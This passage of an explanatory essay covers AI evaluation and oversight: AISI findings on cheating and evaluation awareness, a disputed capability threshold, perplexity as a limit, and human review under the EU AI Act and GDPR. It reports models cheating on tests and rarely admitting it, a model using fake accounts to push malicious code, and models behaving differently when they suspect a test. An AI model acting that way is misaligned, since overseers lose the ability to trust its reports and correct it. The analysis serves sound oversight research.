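Outside evaluators also use language models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI looked for cheating with a language-model monitor and manual review. When asked, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time, so asking them was a poor substitute for these checks.

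The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports measured rates from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The monitor may have missed some cases, so it is sensible to treat these rates as lower bounds, provided that the manual review removed the monitor's false alarms.

### When the model suspects a test

Even a perfect record in tests may not reliably show how a model will behave elsewhere. In an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) was published alongside an independent report on the same events, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts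 to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But Anthropic and AISI disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

The difficulty has grown since then. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Its scores therefore describe almost entirely how it acts when it thinks someone may be testing it.

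Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of cases when it suspects a test and in 20 percent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 96 percent of the time, the measured rate is

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20% ≈ 1.8%

If the model never suspected a test in real use, it would misbehave at more than ten times the measured rate. Running more of the same tests wouldn't correct this underestimate. If the model suspected tests as often in real use as it did during testing, the measured rate could be accurate. The 96 percent figure alone isn't enough to tell which case applies, because it doesn't measure how suspicion changes behaviour.

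*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to measure part of this. An investigator reviewed each audit transcript using tools for reading the model's internal states, and a judge model then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high on 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. These figures are compatible with AISI's 96 percent, since a model can consider that it is being tested without acting on the thought.

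cheema objects that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The direction isn't obvious. A model may behave well because it expects someone to check, or it may attack a real system because it believes the system is simulated. Test scores would be too reassuring in the first case and too alarming in the second.

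Anthropic still rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low, but said the model's suspicion made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company also relied on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and studies of the model's internal workings. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company has also made its tests more realistic, for instance by basing scenarios on real internal transcripts.

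Using several kinds of evidence is the right response, but some of the alternatives are getting weaker too. In AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

### A score close to the line

A developer can limit its own discretion by setting a threshold before it sees the score. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of its own AI research and development. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites an estimate of 1.88 times for Mythos 5.2, with a 95 percent interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When the analysts refitted the statistical model behind the estimate 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more. In the system card, Anthropic nevertheless treated the threshold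 as not reached.

thezvi argues that nobody could confidently rule out a doubling on these figures. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Its policy applies when the company "observes or expects" such an acceleration, and it based the new determination on future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones.

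The dispute shows that a threshold needs a rule for handling uncertainty. Mythos 5.2 falls short of the threshold if the best estimate must exceed 2, but would be treated as crossing it if the developer must show that the true figure is below 2. The second rule is safer, though it may trigger burdensome precautions unnecessarily. Setting either rule in advance would be better than choosing one after the estimate arrives. thezvi similarly complains that it is unclear what score on the biological tests would have changed the decision, but thinks that Anthropic's judgements are usually good and tentatively agrees that misalignment risk remains low.

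### Perplexity as a common limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure that all developers could use. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. Its logarithm is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki suggests limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers wouldn't cross until they could better understand and monitor AI.

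| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

(The last column assumes natural logarithms, the usual convention, and is a geometric average.)

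The proposal's main attraction is that nobody has to list dangerous abilities beforehand. A test of hacking or virology can detect only the ability it was designed for, whereas abilities nobody had predicted have repeatedly appeared as perplexity fell.

People care about what a model can do and whether they can control it, but perplexity measures neither directly. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity in OpenAI's data, despite being almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 might therefore have allowed most of the progress in those years.

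A limit would also change what developers work on. A cap on perplexity could push them towards methods it doesn't cover, such as the reinforcement learning that follows training a model to predict text.

Different companies' scores are also hard to compare. OpenAI calculated its figures on its internal codebase, which other developers can't use. Microsoft's AI chief said the scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki recognises this problem and hopes greater openness will lead to a solution.

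Perplexity could trigger closer inspection, as long as nobody treats a score within the limit as evidence of safety. Somebody would still have to decide when a developer may continue. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

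### The EU's duty to keep reviewers aware

The European Union's AI Act specifies who must make human review possible, at least for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in education, hiring and credit scoring. The shop's email judge is unlikely to be one, but a judge that ranked the shop's job applicants probably would be.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must also enable those people to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias.

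The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies can find the date that applies to them in the version of the Act currently in force.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, providers should have to take measures that actually reduce people's tendency to trust AI too much. A provider could instead read the article as requiring only an on-screen notice about that tendency. Warnings reduced errors in Vicente and Matute's simple tasks, but the Greek teachers who expressed doubts about AI grading still left much of its error uncorrected.

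### Who has to counter the bias

Even on the stricter reading, the duty falls on the provider, which controls only some of the causes. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, decides how many cases each reviewer gets, how much training she has and what happens when she disagrees. A reviewer with 400 cases to approve in four hours has 36 seconds for each, however good the screen is.

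Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that deployers also have to address the causes of the bias that they control. Their interpretation is persuasive, because a reviewer without enough time can hardly have the "necessary support". But a deployer could argue that the legislators would have mentioned the bias in Article 26 if they had meant to include it.

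Countering automation bias can also go too far. A provider worried about Article 14 might design its system to express doubt constantly, so that reviewers reject more of its output. Needless rejections would then harm the deployer, and a qualified job applicant might lose an interview. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's focus on this one bias may reflect a choice to tolerate human mistakes as long as machines don't take over the decision.

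A provider can also avoid Article 14 by deciding under Article 6(3) that a listed system isn't high-risk. One ground is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. No authority checks this decision beforehand. A claim that a person properly reviews the output can therefore exempt a system from the rule meant to make that review effective. Laux and Ruschemeier propose requiring providers to consider automation bias before using the exemption.

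### Proving that nobody really reviewed

Enforcing Article 14 may be harder than interpreting it. One wrong approval doesn't show that a reviewer deferred to the system, because she might have made the same mistake without it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what reviewers knew about automation bias and whether the timing of their decisions suggests inattention.

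People often disagree about the correct decision. In one example, the provider of a hiring system requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, which breaks the rule, but a reviewer might reasonably consider the selection fair because one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law relies less on such statistics, so a court might use a different standard from both the provider and the reviewer.

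For errors of fact, planted cases and a blind audit would provide repeated evidence, which a single decision can't. Laux and Ruschemeier say that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but doubt that legislators will require something so expensive. They suggest instead that the technical standards for the Act refer to the current state of research, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies. That would improve on a bare warning, but a checklist is a rubric, and a company can satisfy every item while its reviewers approve nearly everything.

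### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. For a long time, a company could argue that a decision wasn't automated because an employee had made it.

In 2023, the EU Court of Justice weakened the argument that whoever produces a score doesn't make the decision (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it had only produced a score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would leave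 a gap, because the lender usually can't explain how the agency calculated the score.

This test considers how much the score influences the decision, not just whether a human is involved. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain, a decision can count as automated even if the responsible person had the power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a company could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. They also think SCHUFA's scoring probably isn't AI as the Act defines it, so a system could make automated decisions under the GDPR without being covered by the Act.

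But the ruling doesn't guarantee real human review. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases the person can demand human intervention, but the employee who intervenes may also defer to the score. The ruling also makes the agency's legal position depend on how lenders use its scores, which the agency may not be able to observe.

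Frequent agreement between a lender's decisions and a score doesn't prove that the lender draws strongly on the score. Suppose loan officers who see the scores refuse 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. If other officers, judging the same files without the scores, would refuse 93, the score changes little. If they would refuse only 60, the score accounts for at least 35 of the refusals, even though an officer signed every one.
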